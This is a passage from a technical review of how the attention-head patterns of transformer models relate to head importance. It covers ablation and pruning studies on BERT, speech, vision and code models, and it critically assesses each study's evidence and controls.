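| Diagonal | Within sentences | 16.96 | 25.29 |
| Diagonal | Between sentences | 82.29 | 89.91 |
| Dense-and-vertical | Within sentences | 80.28 | 87.76 |
| Dense-and-vertical | Between sentences | 77.95 | 85.86 |
| All except diagonal | Within sentences | 71.80 | 80.22 |
| All except diagonal | Between sentences | 10.11 | 15.57 |
| All except dense-and-vertical | Within sentences | 14.83 | 23.55 |
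| All except dense-and-vertical | Between sentences | 75.54 | 84.10 |

(The text of the paper gives the first accuracy as 19.96 instead of 16.96. One of the two must be a misprint, but the loss is over 60 points either way.)

Guan and colleagues conclude that diagonal heads are responsible for local information and dense-and-vertical heads for information from other sentences. The claim about diagonal heads is well supported. Accuracy collapses when they cannot attend within sentences, and the model still reaches 71.80% when they are the only heads that can. Their attention between sentences hardly affects accuracy, as expected for heads that mostly attend to close neighbours.

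The evidence about dense-and-vertical heads is more mixed. When they are the only heads that can attend between sentences, accuracy is 75.54%, so they can carry most of the information the model needs from other sentences. But preventing them from doing so lowers accuracy by only 4.9 points, so other heads can carry most of it too. Accuracy falls sharply only when the dense and vertical groups are also blocked, leaving only the diagonal heads able to attend between sentences. A run in which only the dense heads, or only the vertical heads, could attend between sentences would show whether either group does as well alone. The dense-and-vertical group may do well alone just because it has more heads than any other group.

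It is also unclear what counts as a sentence. A SQuAD input has a question and a passage, and the passage usually contains several sentences. Papers on BERT often call each of these two segments a "sentence", and if Guan and colleagues do so here, attention between sentences means attention between the question and the passage. A model that cannot connect the two has no basis for choosing which part of the passage to return. The drop to 10.11% would then be evidence about question answering, but not much evidence about how BERT combines neighbouring sentences.

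### Size, depth and retraining

Removing a group might lower accuracy simply because the group contains many heads. The usual check is to remove random sets of the same size, which Guan and colleagues did not do. But their other results rule out size as the reason accuracy collapsed without the diagonal group. The dense and vertical groups have 151 heads between them, about one and a half times as many as the diagonal group, yet removing both lowered accuracy by only 7.5 points, compared with 78.3 for the diagonal group. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) similarly removed up to 40% of BERT's heads without a noticeable loss, though it started with the least important ones.

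Depth is a more serious problem. Diagonal heads occur in almost every layer of BERT-large, so removing them damages almost every layer, and each layer also receives faulty output from the one before. Vertical heads are concentrated near the end, so removing them leaves most layers unaffected. A good control would therefore match the group's layers as well as its size. For the diagonal group, it would repeatedly remove 102 random heads, with as many from each layer as the diagonal group has, and compare the resulting losses with the group's 78.3 points. The diagonal group's loss would probably still be unusually large. The dense and vertical groups' losses are small, and may or may not exceed those from random heads.

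Retraining could change the results further. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) found that when a model is fine-tuned with some heads missing, the remaining heads compensate roughly equally. They concluded that interpreting heads does little to help decide which ones to prune. *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021) reports that pruning a random half of the heads lowers average accuracy on four GLUE tasks by only 2% relative to the full model. It describes Budhraja and colleagues' results for ordinary BERT as similar. Half of BERT-large's heads would be 192, almost twice the number in the diagonal group.

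These results do not contradict Guan and colleagues', because removing heads from a finished model shows which ones it has come to rely on, while removing them before fine-tuning shows which ones it needs to learn the task. The diagonal heads are clearly essential to the finished model, but nobody has shown that BERT-large could not learn to answer SQuAD questions without them.

The effect of pruning also depends on the task. Random pruning harmed multilingual BERT's performance much more on XNLI, which tests inference in many languages, than on the GLUE tasks. SQuAD requires the exact words of an answer, so a model has to find where the answer begins and ends. Attention to neighbouring words is probably very useful for that, but it may be less useful for deciding whether a film review is positive.

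### Speech: the same winner, with exceptions

Yang, Liu and Lee did a similar experiment on speech models. They ranked the heads on each of three scores (diagonal, vertical and global) and zeroed them one after another, starting with the highest. They checked how well the model could still reconstruct sound, and how well classifiers could recognise phonemes and speakers from its output. This gives a curve for each score instead of a single loss per group, and comparing the curves at equal numbers of zeroed heads avoids the problem of unequal group sizes.

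Diagonal heads again mattered most. Removing just 24 of them sharply reduced performance on all three tasks. Vertical heads came second, mainly because losing them made it harder to recognise speakers. Removing global heads, the equivalent of dense ones, did the least damage. Yang, Liu and Lee could remove more than half of the heads without reducing performance.

Removing global or vertical heads even improved phoneme accuracy. Yang, Liu and Lee suspect that vertical heads mix in sounds from distant parts of the recording, which blurs the information about the current phoneme. The results of removing the most diagonal heads first support this. Phoneme accuracy fell steeply over the first 24 heads and then rose again, because the next heads were more vertical or global than diagonal.

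They also limited every head to frames within a fixed distance, and found that a moderate limit could improve the model's output. In BERT, by contrast, accuracy collapsed when only the diagonal heads could attend between sentences. The tasks can explain the difference, since a phoneme lasts a fraction of a second and most of the evidence for it is close by, while a question and its answer can be a hundred words apart. The low ranking of global heads may therefore hold only for tasks like the speech one, so it is less informative than the finding that diagonal heads matter in both cases.

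Some broad attention is useful, even in speech. Yang, Liu and Lee compared removing heads by the global ranking with removing those with the smallest maximum weights first. The two methods selected some different heads, and removing those chosen by the global score did less harm to speaker recognition. Most of the heads selected only by the maximum-weight method attended widely but clearly avoided certain sounds, such as silence. Yang, Liu and Lee suggest that such heads help identify speakers by leaving out frames that carry little information about the voice.

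### Removing sink heads from large language models

The closest equivalent of BERT's vertical group in current language models is the heads that attend mainly to the first token. Sok and colleagues ranked heads by the average attention they give to that token and zeroed the output of the top eighth. They left the first and last layers unchanged and did not retrain the models. The table gives scores before and after, in per cent. The first column averages eight multiple-choice benchmarks. GSM8K tests school maths problems that models solve step by step, and HumanEval asks for short computer programs.

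| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 |

Removing the sink heads cuts Qwen3-4B's score on maths problems by almost two thirds and Gemma-3-4B's score for summarising long government reports by about half, from 0.270 to 0.140. On multiple-choice questions, however, the sink heads look as dispensable as BERT's vertical heads did on SQuAD.

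A worked solution takes many predictions, rather than the single one needed for a multiple-choice answer, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a damaged model has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, it will get through a hundred steps only 37% of the time. Removing sink heads may therefore do a little harm to every prediction that becomes noticeable only in long outputs. Some of these heads may also have a function in reasoning that multiple-choice questions rarely require. SQuAD doesn't require long outputs either, because BERT marks the start and end of the answer in a single pass. The small loss from removing the vertical group could therefore be a poor guide to what similar heads do in models that generate text.

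Sok and colleagues' method usually did better than pruning by the size of weights and activations, but they did not compare it with random removal. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) included random sets of heads in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They tested 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 language models, zeroed the selected heads, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. They selected heads separately for each input, so a head can be inactive for one question and active for the next.

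Choosing heads by their attention to the first token allowed an average of 4.6% of all heads to be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other methods for each model raised this to 12.2%. The most reliable method was to pick heads whose outputs are short compared with those of other heads in the same layer. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis of BERT, since a head can contribute nothing whether its attention map is striking or unremarkable. A group based only on the shape of the map will miss heads with unremarkable maps that contribute nothing because their value vectors are short.

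Attention to the first token worked worst in the OLMo-2 models, where it identified between 0.4% and 2.1% of heads as removable, compared with 8% to 21% for output length. This is weak evidence about sink heads, however, because one of these models seems to have hardly any on MMLU. To select 15% of that model's heads, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to include every head that gave the first token more than 7.7% of its attention, so most of the selected heads could be giving over 90% of their attention to other tokens. Attention to the first token was the best criterion in three of the 14 models, including Qwen2.5-14B.

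### Replacing one pattern with another

*ART* tests dense attention in the first two layers of large language models and sorts the heads there into uniform, local and scattered types. In a preliminary experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, it masked increasing numbers of each type, using 200 questions from each of four datasets. Masking even one local head clearly lowered accuracy. Masking a few uniform or scattered heads made little difference and sometimes helped, and uniform heads were the most dispensable.

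They then tried to make the uniform heads more useful. *ART* keeps a uniform head's value matrix but gives it the map of a local head from the same layer, or an average of several of them. By default, it changes a tenth of the heads in each of the two layers, rounded down. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, so it changes three in each, or six of the model's 1,024 heads.

Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.4 points in all seven models tested. On individual benchmarks, some scores fell, and most of the gains are too small to be convincing, since the sampling error for 1,000 questions can be as large as 1.6 points. But a small benefit is plausible because every model's average improved. The result also supports the view that a few uniform heads in early layers are redundant, since removing their usual attention didn't lower any model's average accuracy.

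The reverse replacement, which gives local heads uniform attention, is closer to Guan and colleagues' experiment:

| Model | Local heads | TruthfulQA | LogiQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unchanged | 51.2 | 50.7 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Made uniform | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unchanged | 46.5 | 38.8 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Made uniform | 38.5 | 31.5 | 64.5 |

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, are multiple-choice tests here. Guessing would score well above zero, so Qwen2.5-7B must have stopped giving usable answers. Changing a few heads in two layers thus did about as much damage as changing all 102 diagonal heads of BERT-large. Llama-3.1-8B was damaged much less, so it is risky to generalise from one model, as the BERT experiments do.

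The rows are not strictly comparable, because the scores for the unchanged models match those from *ART*'s main test of about 1,000 questions per dataset, while the others come from samples of 200. This difference cannot explain a fall as large as the one from 93.2 to 7.5, but it probably explains why *ART* itself appears to make Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse on TruthfulQA and GSM8K here, although it improves both in the main test.

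The heads that *ART* calls local may not always be local. It ranks heads by the average ratio between each attention weight and an even share, inverting any ratio below 1. This measure ignores position, so a head that always attends to the previous token gets the same score as one that attends just as strongly to the first token. The highest-ranked heads are therefore the most concentrated ones, and *ART* relies on plots of the attention maps to show that they are local. The label may usually be right, since sinks are less common in early layers. Repeating the experiment with a measure of distance would show whether Qwen2.5-7B depends on nearby tokens or on a few sharply focused heads.

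## Whether a head's group predicts its own importance

BERT-large answers almost no SQuAD questions correctly without its diagonal heads, but removing any single one of them might barely reduce its accuracy. Experiments that remove one head at a time show that most heads are dispensable on their own.

### Removing one head at a time

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and then zeroed the output of each of its 144 heads in turn, without retraining. Most removals hardly changed accuracy, and some raised it. They did the same to each of the 96 heads in the encoder of an English–French translation model, the part that reads the English text. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. The most harmful removal lowered the score of 36.05 by 0.53 points.

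The effect of removing a single head, or a whole group, is a poor guide to the effect of removing more heads. When Michel and colleagues kept only a fifth of the encoder heads, the model's score fell to about 30, even though the 96 changes from removing one head at a time add up to a gain of about 2.6 points. If the heads worked independently, that sum would mean the model translates better with no encoder attention at all.

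To remove many heads, they ranked them by a different score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here $\xi_h$ is a switch that multiplies the head's output (1 for on, 0 for off), and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's error on input $x$. The score is high if turning the head down slightly would change the error a lot. The absolute value keeps inputs where the head helps from cancelling inputs where it hurts. Pruning by this score worked better than pruning by the single-head losses, perhaps because accuracy changes only when an answer flips, which makes small accuracy losses noisy.

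Most layers also have more heads than they need. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in one layer of BERT-base, accuracy changed by between −0.96 and +0.10 points, depending on the layer, and no change was significant. But the translation model lost 13.56 BLEU points when they kept only one head in its last layer of attention from the French output to the English input. A head's importance can therefore depend heavily on its position in the model, whatever its attention map looks like.

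Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT-base by replacing their attention weights with uniform ones. On every task, disabling certain heads raised the score. The gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling the whole first layer raised the score on RTE, a small entailment dataset, by 3.2 points. On QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points.

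These gains are probably overstated. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so the 3.2-point gain is about nine answers, and it is the best result from 12 layers. The best result from 144 heads is even more likely to be due to luck. But picking the best result can't explain all of the improvement, because disabling a random head also helped on average on MRPC and RTE.

Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that link words by meaning, such as linking "agitated" to the person who is agitated. Disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any task. The STS-B and RTE models relied instead on two heads that attend strongly to words occurring in both sentences. Comparing words is a sensible way to do both tasks, so here a head's function explains its importance. The shape of its attention pattern would not explain it, because a repeated word can be at any distance.

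### Which heads survive pruning

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) asked whether the heads that a fine-tuned model needs have anything in common. They fine-tuned BERT-base five times on each of nine GLUE tasks, with different random starting weights for the classifier each time. They then repeatedly removed the heads and feed-forward networks with the lowest $I_h$, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original score, and called what remained a "good" subnetwork.

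The five runs agreed little on which heads to keep, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15 to 0.32 (1 means full agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance). This suggests that the task did not depend on a few special heads. Most heads had similarly low scores, so small differences decided which ones were removed. A head's importance also depended on the model's feed-forward networks. The model needed 22% of its heads when it kept all of these networks, but 49% when it lost a quarter of them.

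Prasanna and colleagues next classified the attention maps into Kovaleva and colleagues' five classes, using a network trained on the same 400 hand-labelled maps. The correlation between a head surviving in all five runs for a task and having heterogeneous maps, the class that might carry linguistic information, was 0.015. It was 0.025 when they weighted attention by the length of the vectors it multiplies, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend.

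They concluded that meaningful attention patterns do not explain the good subnetworks. "Meaningful" here refers to the heterogeneous class, so survival could still be linked to other patterns. The surviving heads had considerably more vertical and block maps than BERT-base as a whole. This seems to conflict with Guan and colleagues' finding that removing all 51 vertical heads lowered the score by only 1.4 points. The tasks may explain the difference, because most GLUE models predict from the [CLS] vector and so may depend more on attention to special tokens than a SQuAD model does. Weighting by vector length reduced the surplus of vertical maps, but the surviving heads on three tasks still relied heavily on that pattern.

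Retraining made the choice of heads matter even less. When Prasanna and colleagues reset subnetworks to their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them again, random ones did almost as well as good ones. "Bad" subnetworks, built from discarded parts, averaged 0.67 over the tasks, about the same as an older type of language model (0.68). However, the bad subnetworks had the advantage of sharing some parts with the good ones, because they had to be the same size and the good ones usually contained over half the model.

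In Voita and colleagues' translation models, pruning removed the positional and syntactic heads last, which supports the opposite view. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) attributes the disagreement to the experiments' design. Studies that keep the other heads fixed mostly find no strong link between having an interpretable pattern and being important. Voita and colleagues trained the model while pruning it, so the remaining heads could adapt, and those heads tended to be interpretable. But a head may change its function during this training, so its final pattern is weak evidence about the original head. The models also differed before pruning. Rogers and colleagues point out that most heads in Voita and colleagues' models were already syntactic, whereas most heads in Prasanna and colleagues' models had simple patterns.

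In Voita and colleagues' models, one head was far more important than the others in the first layer, and it attended to the rarest words in a sentence. In models trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one. The distance feature would not capture this preference.

*VTrans* (2024) gives some evidence that a head's attention pattern is related to its importance. It shrank BERT-base by half for SST-2, and the heads it removed often focused on special tokens or the current token, or spread their attention broadly. But the comparison is only visual, and it removed many heads from layers 10 to 12. Guan and colleagues found vertical heads mostly in late layers, so the vertical heads may have been removed because of their depth rather than their pattern.

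*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that depth predicts importance in large language models. If token vectors become very similar in the highest layers, their keys do too. The attention scores are then almost constant, so the softmax gives nearly equal weights and the head can no longer select particular tokens. This would make late heads dense and dispensable. But Sok and colleagues found uniform heads mainly in the lower layers of Gemma-3-4B, so the argument does not fit every model's attention maps, even if late heads are often less important.

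### Keeping one head from each cluster

Bian and colleagues used groups differently. They did not ask which groups are important, but assumed that heads in the same group can stand in for each other. Their procedure for BERT-base has five steps:

1. Feed 1,000 random sequences of tokens into the pretrained model.
2. Compute the redundancy matrix from the attention maps.
3. Use spectral clustering to make as many clusters as there are heads to keep.
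4. Keep one representative head per cluster, chosen with the silhouette score, and delete the rest.
5. Fine-tune the smaller model on the task.

Pruning 85% of the heads, which leaves 22, lowered the score by less than 5% on SST-2, MRPC, QQP and RTE. On MNLI and QNLI, the drop stayed below 5% with up to 75% of the heads pruned, which leaves 36.

Only the last step needs data from the task, because the redundancy matrix hardly depends on the input. Matrices from different GLUE tasks correlate strongly with each other and with the one from random tokens, and they change little during fine-tuning. Bian and colleagues suspect that this is because many heads attend mostly to [CLS] and [SEP], which are in every input.

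The same property limits the method, because random tokens have no grammar and two heads that differ only on real sentences can look like duplicates. For example, the head that Clark and colleagues found for direct objects of verbs attends mostly to [SEP] when there is no object. On random tokens it might look like any idle vertical head, and the procedure could delete it.

The general result did not hold for CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, or for STS-B. Bian and colleagues attribute this to small validation sets, but MRPC and RTE have even smaller ones. The scoring may be a better explanation. Always choosing the most common answer gives 68% accuracy on MRPC, whereas CoLA and STS-B are scored by correlation, and guessing gives a correlation of about zero. A damaged model can therefore lose more points on CoLA and STS-B, and the good results on other tasks may partly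 reflect lenient scoring.

It is also unclear how much the clusters contributed. Bian and colleagues left comparisons with other pruning methods to later work, and Prasanna and colleagues found that even random subnetworks of BERT can recover well with fine-tuning. Those subnetworks were much larger than 15% of the model, though, so this does not show that 22 random heads would do as well. The pruned models show that most heads in a cluster are unnecessary if the model can adapt to losing them.

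### Similar heads and backup heads

In an image model, Li and colleagues found heads with similar patterns but very different importance. They zeroed one head at a time for 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how much the probability of the correct category fell. They also measured how much the output of the head's own layer changed, using the cosine distance between the output vectors before and after zeroing.

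Li and colleagues found that two heads in the first layer (layer 0) had by far the largest effects on the prediction. In one of them, head 4, every patch attends to itself, which appears as a diagonal in the attention map. When they removed this head for a picture of a macaw, "macaw" dropped out of the model's five most likely answers. Heads with fainter, less consistent diagonals were much less important, and they think those differences explain why. That is plausible, but they did not test it by gradually weakening head 4's diagonal. If they are right, their clusters could not have predicted head 4's importance, because they discarded the strength of attention before clustering.

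The other vital head, head 9, matters because [CLS] attends to itself, which is one weight out of the 38,809 in the head's attention map. The head's attention between patches, which Li and colleagues used to define the patterns, is not unusual.

Head 4 of layer 1 makes every patch attend to the one above. Removing it changes the layer's output considerably but barely affects the final prediction. Li and colleagues explain that head 3 of layer 2 does the same thing and so compensates for the removal. Measuring only the prediction would have made the earlier head look useless. To confirm the explanation, we would want to see the prediction get worse when both heads are removed.

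Researchers have studied such backup more closely in language models. A standard test uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, several heads called name-movers attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name and copy it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup name-mover whose contribution to the model's preference for the correct name rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the main name-movers are removed.

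The backup already gives the name 29% of its attention in the intact model. Attention to the correct name distinguishes the known backups from other heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, meaning that a random backup scores higher than a random other head 96% of the time. So a pattern can predict what a head is able to do, even when the head currently contributes little. But the pattern here is attention to a word with a particular role, on sentences designed for the purpose, rather than a general shape like diagonal or vertical.

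Some heads push against the correct answer in the intact model and push less when the main heads are removed, so the model can partly recover without a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this explains much apparent self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured both effects in GPT-2 XL after removing ten heads that retrieve the answer from the context. The model made up for 0.97 logits (a logit is a raw score before the softmax). Weaker opposition accounted for 0.32 of this, and changes in the contributions of other parts accounted for 0.51. When 20 or more heads were removed, the other parts accounted for at least twice as much of the recovery as weaker opposition did. Whether the recovery comes from backups or weaker opposition, the loss from removing a head understates what the head was contributing.

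### Letting training choose the heads

Książek and colleagues combine clustering and pruning in one paper, but the clusters do not choose the heads. Their pruning method, SAPER, gives each head $i$ a learned score $r_i$ and turns it into a soft switch:

$$p_i = \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{b - r_i}{\alpha}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Lap}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The threshold $b$ makes the switches add up to $k$, the number of heads to keep, and $\alpha$ is a negative number that training moves towards zero. With $\alpha = -0.1$, a head scoring 0.2 above the threshold has a switch of 0.93, and one scoring 0.2 below has a switch of 0.07. With $\alpha = -0.02$, the switches are almost exactly 1 and 0. Because the switches change gradually with the scores, ordinary training can adjust the scores to improve the model's results.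 SAPER then keeps the top $k$ heads and continues training the rest of the model, while the heads stay frozen in the ImageNet experiments.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the larger DINOv2 model, which has 144 heads and scores 84.1% before pruning. Distillation trains the pruned model to match the original's internal vectors instead of training it on labels.

| Heads kept | Fine-tuned on labels | Distilled |
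|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58.8% | 73.0% |
| 12 | 64.3% | 77.5% |
| 24 | 74.8% | 80.6% |
| 48 | 79.7% | 82.0% |

With six heads, at least half of the 12 layers have none, yet the distilled model identifies 73% of images correctly among 1,000 categories. The feed-forward networks remain, and computation falls by only about a third. The training method also matters a lot. With six heads, distillation adds 14 percentage points to accuracy, nearly as much as keeping 18 more heads adds when the model learns from labels.

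Książek and colleagues plotted all the heads by the average, maximum and spread of their attention to patches. In one example, the 24 heads that SAPER retained were scattered across the whole plot, which is evidence against a simple rule like "keep this type". The scatter fits Bian and colleagues' idea that a model needs one head of each kind, but 24 random heads would be scattered too. The plot also captures only 14% to 19% of the variation between heads, so heads that look close together or far apart may not be. The paper mainly compares SAPER with RAPTOR, which reached 81.2% with 24 heads and about twice the computation. A comparison with random heads, retrained in the same way, would be a better test of whether the choice of heads matters.

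### Grouping by contribution

If shape is a poor guide to importance, an alternative is to describe heads by what they contribute. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's result fairly among its members. For a head $h$, it is the average improvement from adding the head to sets $A$ of other heads:

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{A \in Q} \big[V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A)\big]$$

$V$ is the model's accuracy, and the sets in $Q$ come from adding the heads in different orders. Suppose two heads do the same job, and accuracy is 90% with either or both of them but 50% with neither. Removing just one head leaves accuracy at 90%, so both look useless. The Shapley value gives each head 20 points, because a head adds 40 points when it joins first and none when it joins second, and the Shapley value averages over the two orders.

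In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) computed Shapley values for the heads of BERT-base and RoBERTa, a similar model with more training, but used them to cluster grammatical constructions rather than heads. They took 67 constructions from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and trained each model to pick the correct sentence. They then used k-means to sort the constructions into ten clusters based on each construction's 144 values, one per head. Two constructions are in the same cluster if the model relies on similar heads for both.

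Many clusters made linguistic sense. One, for example, grouped constructions in which a word like "himself" must match an earlier noun. To test the clusters, Fekete and Bjerva removed the ten most valuable heads for one construction and measured how much accuracy fell on others. In three of the six BERT clusters tested, accuracy fell significantly more on constructions in the same cluster than on those outside it. Only two of 125 random clusters produced such a difference, so the three results are unlikely to be due to chance.

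The clusters are less stable. When Fekete and Bjerva repeated k-means for BERT, the new clusters matched the original ones with an average purity of 0.50, compared with 0.28 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. The Shapley values are also approximate because, to save time, the calculation stops once fewer than half of the heads remain. If ten heads are interchangeable, all ten are removed by then in fewer than one in a thousand removal orders, so the method would give them almost no credit. This weakens the Shapley value's main advantage in a model with as many similar heads as BERT.

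Grouping the heads by contribution would require transposing the table, so that each head has 67 values, one per construction, and clustering the heads by those values. Comparing these groups with clusters based on attention maps would test whether heads whose maps have the same shape contribute to the same constructions.

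## Predicting a code model's errors from attention patterns

A head's group describes its attention averaged over many inputs, so it cannot explain why a model gets one answer right and another wrong. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), Katzy, Popescu and colleagues instead grouped the individual attention maps that each head produces and tested whether these groups can predict a model's mistakes.

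Katzy and colleagues studied StarCoder2, a 2024 family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and 720, 1,152 and 1,920 attention heads, respectively. Much stronger code models now exist, but StarCoder2's training data are public, so the researchers could choose Java files that the models had not seen.

### Treating attention maps as images

For each input, they hid a short piece of a file, cut the input to exactly 256 tokens and had the model fill the gap. Each attention map was therefore a 256 × 256 grid of weights, which they treated as a greyscale image. The fixed size makes the maps easy to compare, but longer inputs might produce other patterns.

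They first took the logarithm of every weight, because a few tokens receive most of the attention. Suppose three weights are 0.8, 0.01 and 0.001. The first two differ by 0.79 and the last two by only 0.009, so a network trained on the raw weights would learn little except where the largest ones are. The natural logarithms are −0.2, −4.6 and −6.9, with gaps of 4.4 and 2.3. Without the logarithms, the network failed to reconstruct the maps. But taking logarithms also makes weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ as much as weights of 0.1 and 0.01, although such tiny weights usually have little effect on a head's output. Some of the patterns may therefore consist of details that hardly affect the model.

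The network, called AP-MAE, is a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. It divides a map into squares of 32 × 32 weights and discards the squares above the diagonal, which are empty because StarCoder2 attends only backwards. AP-MAE receives half of the remaining 36 squares and predicts the rest, for example by continuing a diagonal line through a hidden square. Katzy and colleagues trained one AP-MAE for each model size, on 72 million maps. They then used the encoder to turn each map into 512 numbers.

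AP-MAE's training data included only attention maps from correct answers, because wrong answers might come with unusual maps that would disrupt training. AP-MAE may therefore describe maps from wrong answers less accurately. It also does worse on maps from models it was not trained on. On maps from the 7-billion-parameter model, the version trained on the 15-billion-parameter model had a 40% higher reconstruction error than the version trained on the 7-billion-parameter model itself.

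### Clusters inside each head

Katzy and colleagues chose ten kinds of gap. Nine cover particular parts of Java code, such as variable names, numbers, text strings, operators, closing brackets and line endings, and the tenth is at a random place. For each kind they took 10,000 inputs, half of which the model had completed correctly. They added 10,000 inputs of random tokens, which gave 110,000 maps per head.

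UMAP, which has a similar purpose to t-SNE, reduced the 512 numbers for each map to eight. HDBSCAN then identified clusters as crowded regions separated by emptier ones. Unlike k-means, it determines the number of clusters itself and can leave unusual points unassigned. That number still depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size, which the paper does not report. The largest model has 211 million maps, too many to cluster together, so Katzy and colleagues ran UMAP and HDBSCAN separately for each head.

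Each of these clusters contains maps from a single head, unlike the k-means groups of BERT-large, and the head's label can change with every prediction. The procedure does not match similar clusters across heads, so cluster 3 might contain diagonal maps in one head and vertical maps in the next. The labels therefore cannot be used to count how many heads are diagonal or vertical.

The plotted counts go up to about 200 clusters per head. Katzy and colleagues describe a trend towards more variety in larger models, but the 15-billion-parameter model has fewer highly varied heads than the 7-billion-parameter one. Differences between the three AP-MAE encoders could also affect the counts.

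A high cluster count may not mean many distinct shapes. Katzy and colleagues show two maps from different clusters that have similar square structures at different scales. They attribute the separation to the autoencoder, which represents each map as a whole rather than as a combination of smaller parts. But if the two maps came from different heads, they could not have shared a cluster anyway.

### What remains with random tokens

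Katzy and colleagues used random tokens to check whether heads produce the same patterns whatever the input. Few recognisable structures remained. One attention map had diagonals like those seen with real code, but the square structures were absent. The researchers suggest that squares may indicate that a head is doing meaningful computation.

Some attention structure should survive regardless of the input. According to Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, the attention sink on the first token arises because tokens can only attend backwards, and it doesn't require meaningful text. Bian and colleagues' redundancy matrix for BERT also barely changed when the input was random tokens.

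The squares might also simply reflect repeated tokens, even in a head that contributes nothing to the answer. Code is full of repeated names, brackets and indentation, whereas 256 tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary contain almost no repeats. Shuffling the tokens of real files would be a better control, because it keeps the repeats and destroys the meaning. The published evidence also consists of only five example maps. The random inputs went through the same clustering as the code, so Katzy and colleagues could have counted how many maps from random inputs share a cluster with maps from real code.

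### From clusters to errors

For each of the ten kinds of gap, Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the code model's answer was right. Its input is one cluster label per head, or 1,920 labels for the largest model. The classifier treats each head as a separate variable, so it works even though labels cannot be compared between heads. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

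Accuracy in predicting errors ranged from 55% to just over 70%. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the answers were right. Accuracy was lowest for variable names, text strings, true/false values and random gaps, at 55% to 60%, and highest for line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model. With 10,000 examples per task, even 55% is much too high to be luck, so the attention patterns carry some information about errors.

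Attention patterns carry too little information about a code model's errors to give useful warnings. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 900 of them right, and a classifier uses attention patterns to judge which are wrong, with 70% accuracy on both right and wrong predictions. It flags 70 of the 100 errors but also 270 correct answers, so only about a fifth of its warnings are justified.

The line-ending result may also be easier to achieve than it looks. The correct answer in this task is always a line ending, so the model is wrong mostly when it is about to write something else. The classifier may only need to detect what the model is about to write, which is visible in the output anyway. Closing brackets have the same problem, but variable names and numbers do not, because their correct answers vary.

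Katzy and colleagues do not compare the classifier with the model's own confidence (the probability it gives to its answer), which matters because confidence requires no extra computation. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison when predicting whether whole programs pass their tests. It treats a head's attention map as a network of tokens in which strong attention makes a short link. One of its main features is the total length of the shortest set of links that connects every generated token to the prompt, directly or through other tokens. A large total means that the head connects the program only weakly to the prompt.

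The table gives ROC-AUC scores for StarCoder2-7B as percentages, where 50 is chance level. MBPP contains short programming problems like HumanEval's, and BigCodeBench has more practical ones.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 69.4 | 61.9 | 79.4 |
| CodeTD | 82.5 | 81.4 | 83.7 |

Attention maps can therefore add information beyond confidence, at least when the classifier has trained on similar problems. The advantage mostly disappeared when Voronkova and colleagues trained the classifier on one benchmark and tested it on another. CodeTD then scored 67.7 on MBPP, where confidence scored 63.8, and 66.0 on HumanEval, where confidence scored 71.8. Much of what CodeTD learns may be specific to the benchmark it trains on.

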